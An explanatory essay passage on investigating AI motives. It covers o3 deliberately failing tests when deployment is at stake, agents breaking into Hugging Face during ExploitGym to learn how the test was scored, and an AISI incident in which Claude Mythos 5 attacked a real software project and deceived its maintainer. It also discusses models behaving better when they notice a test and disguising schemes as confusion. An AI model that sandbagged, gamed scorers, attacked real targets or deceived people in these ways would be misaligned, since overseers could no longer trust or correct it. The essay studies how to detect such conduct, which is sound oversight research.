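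The forensics team replied that only consequences about deployment would conflict with a prompt that mentions deployment, so only those would confuse o3. The critic then produced results from prompts without the sentence about deployment. In many of them, o3 still failed on purpose when the consequences concerned deployment or its abilities, and it showed no significant sign of doing so for other consequences. The team accepted that this answered their objection. They had already said they regretted writing "fully explained" and were much less sure about o3 than about R1. The critic claimed only that avoiding the consequences explains at least some of o3's behaviour.

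Suppose an employee takes pens home from the office because the rules about supplies are vague. Clearer rules would stop him, but he wanted the pens all along. Similarly, a model might want to be deployed all along, but fail the test only when it can tell itself that the user would approve. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Situation | The model is only confused | The model wants deployment and needs an excuse |
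|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions, deployment at stake | Fails on purpose | Fails on purpose |
| Clear instructions, deployment at stake | Does its best | Does its best |
| Unclear instructions, something else at stake | Fails on purpose | Does its best |

Changing the consequence can separate these two explanations, but clarifying the instructions cannot. The critic also suspected that some combination of edits could make almost any misbehaviour disappear. The team developed their changes on R1 and applied them to o3 without adjustment, so they had not searched for such a combination. That is a good answer to the charge of searching, but it doesn't address the problem of the excuse.

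### How a series of tests can favour the first idea

Singh and colleagues advise investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the test would have worked if the hypothesis were true. This is sensible for a single test, because experiments on models often go wrong in unexpected ways. For instance, when the researchers presented the secret-number task as a casual game to see whether Kimi would cheat less, the new wording also led Kimi to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick.

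If investigators count successful predictions in full and mostly ignore failed ones, a wrong hypothesis can survive for a long time. Suppose it has a 30% chance of passing each test by accident. After five independent tests, there is an 83% chance that it has passed at least one. An investigator who explains away the failures would then have an experimental result that seems to confirm the wrong hypothesis.

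Testing one motive at a time can also lead an overseer to miss a goal. When the researchers moved the company in the investor email from Myanmar to Sweden, the warning rate fell only from 65% to 59%, which could have been chance. After they had removed several stronger reasons for a warning, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country had mattered, but the other reasons had usually been enough to prompt a warning without it.

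*Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody knows the models' true motives. A better check would use cases where the motives are known. The researchers suggest creating two models that do the same harmful thing, one deliberately and one by mistake, and testing whether an investigation incriminates only the first. They have experimented with a payment that goes to an address one letter different from a friend's. One model has secret instructions to send it there, while the other has the wrong address throughout its record and believes it is paying the friend. Until investigators pass tests like this, it is hard to know whether they can detect bad intent or only explain it away.

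### Keeping explanations apart from measurements

CHIVE, an automated system from Anthropic and its fellows programme, investigates thousands of odd behaviours without treating its own explanations as correct. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe four steps:

1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
2. Have a second AI read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
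3. Have an AI investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate AI judge how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so with 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and its range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. The investigator concluded that Gemma had given too much weight to names that suggest a range.

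That explanation is convincing, but the experiment measured only what happened when the names changed. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes, so they score other AIs only on how well they predict the effects of edits. A typical question is whether renaming the inputs would change Gemma's description of the range. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less.

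Anyone can check such an answer by running the two prompts again, so it doesn't depend on the investigator's judgement. If the researchers had scored AIs on how well they matched the investigator's explanations, an AI with the same blind spots would have received full marks for repeating the investigator's mistakes.

Although CHIVE scores only the edits, it still covers only the causes that its investigator thought of testing. Its thresholds also leave out moderate causes. Removing the ethical problem from Kimi's investor email lowered the rate of warnings by 30 points, the largest effect of any single change. That edit would still count as neither yes nor no.

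Karvonen and colleagues used these questions to test three tools that read a network's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. All three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none helped an AI predict the effects of edits better than it could from the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool describes internal activity in ordinary language, and its descriptions identified the relevant part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

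This affects how much weight to give claims about what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues cite a claim in one of Anthropic's reports on its models that a model considered its way around a permission legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it considered the workaround illegitimate, and testing that requires a separate experiment. Most behaviours in CHIVE were simpler than elaborate deception, such as coding mistakes. The tools may do better on elaborate deception, but the researchers acknowledge that failing on easy cases is not an encouraging sign for harder ones.

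### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

Real incidents are harder to investigate than test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. Early reports, such as The Decoder's, gave OpenAI's explanation that the agents wanted to steal the answers. But METR's investigators concluded in August that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

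The order of events is good evidence for this. METR found that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every problem. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept such cheats. An agent that can already cheat on every problem gains little from a stolen answer, but a lot from knowing what the scorer will accept.

The two motives call for different precautions. If the agents had wanted answers, OpenAI could have prevented this by storing the answers somewhere else, but that would not stop agents that want to understand the scorer.

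But learning how a test is scored is usually a means to another goal. The agents may have wanted high scores, which would fit the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured. Or they may have believed that their task was to get a solution accepted by any available means. OpenAI could test these explanations in a sealed copy of the environment by giving agents a full description of the scorer and telling them clearly that cheats don't count as solutions. Agents that had misunderstood the task should then stop cheating, while agents that wanted high scores should continue if they thought cheating would work.

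The agents may not all have had the same motive, either. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. At least one refused and described another agent's activity as malicious.

The investigators also had limited time and data. METR says that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Even if the three investigators had divided the messages between them and read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds per message. They presumably relied on samples, searches or AI summaries, which all work better for someone who already knows what to look for. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so even the agents' own records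 were not fully reliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except in cases it points out.

The seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on did not cover how training had produced the agents' behaviour. Yet METR wants investigations of serious incidents to examine which motives drove the misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment, according to The Decoder. A finding that training had often rewarded agents for getting past a scorer, for example, would have supported reward-seeking as the explanation.

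METR has since agreed wider terms with another company, Anthropic, which is letting it investigate several incidents involving Claude for an initial eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

### Whether the model thought it was only a test

Another incident led investigators to test a different innocent explanation, that a model didn't know its actions were real. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by AI agents against real people and organisations. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and deceived its maintainer. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned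 off some of their safety filters.

In model forensics, a model that thinks its target is fictional counts as making a mistake. In August, AISI could not yet say how far the agent had believed its target was fictional, and called the evidence "a mixed picture", as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

By October, AISI had replayed the scenario with changes. In one version, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't make the model attack less often, which suggests that it hadn't attacked only because it thought the target was fictional. The model also seemed to know that such an attack would do harm, since it often said so when asked separately.

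Both results count against an innocent mistake, but neither is decisive. A model convinced it is in a test may treat a statement that the target is real as part of the test. Kimi's answers about the secret number also show that a model can condemn an action when asked about it separately, yet consider it legitimate while doing it. AISI could learn more by asking the model, partway through a replay, how likely the target is to be real. If being told the target is real raised the model's estimate and it still attacked just as often, an innocent mistake would be a much less plausible explanation.

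Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have better values, or they may behave better when they notice a test. Comparing runs with and without such remarks would help only a little, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

In its own assessment of the incident, also published in October, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement describes how the model pursued its goal but doesn't identify the goal. A model might deceive someone to finish its task, to get a high score or to cause harm.

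In some other incidents that Anthropic has examined, it is more plausible that Claude believed everything was simulated. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. An investigator could replay those incidents with an accurate description of the connection. If Claude then stopped, its false belief was probably an important cause.

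### What to conclude when the evidence is unclear

Many incidents cannot be replayed. An April 2026 study sorted publicly reported cases of AI scheming using a classifier that labels unclear cases as ordinary error by default. This default is a reasonable correction, because incidents that look like plots are more likely to attract attention and people can be quick to see intention in a machine. It also protects the credibility of the remaining cases. Singh and colleagues worry that a history of sensational stories will make people less likely to believe a genuine case.

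Treating uncertain cases as ordinary errors by default produces fewer false confirmations of scheming but misses more goals. Suppose a classifier is unsure about 300 reports, 20 of which involve scheming. Calling all 300 ordinary errors gets 280 right and misses the 20 schemes. Calling them all scheming misses none but makes 280 false accusations. The default is the better guess, but the 20 schemes it misses are also false confirmations of error, because it attributes deliberate acts to error without evidence.

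The better guess may still be a poor basis for deciding what to do. Suppose that overlooking a scheme costs a company 50 times as much as investigating an innocent mistake. The company should investigate whenever the probability of scheming is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. In the example, that probability is 20 in 300, or about 7%, so the company should investigate all 300 unclear cases even though 280 of them are innocent mistakes.

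Counting unclear cases as errors by default can also distort trends. If models become better at making deliberate misbehaviour look like confusion, more of their schemes will be counted as errors. The number of recorded schemes could then stay level while the real number rises. Recording unclear cases separately would make this easier to notice, because their number would grow.
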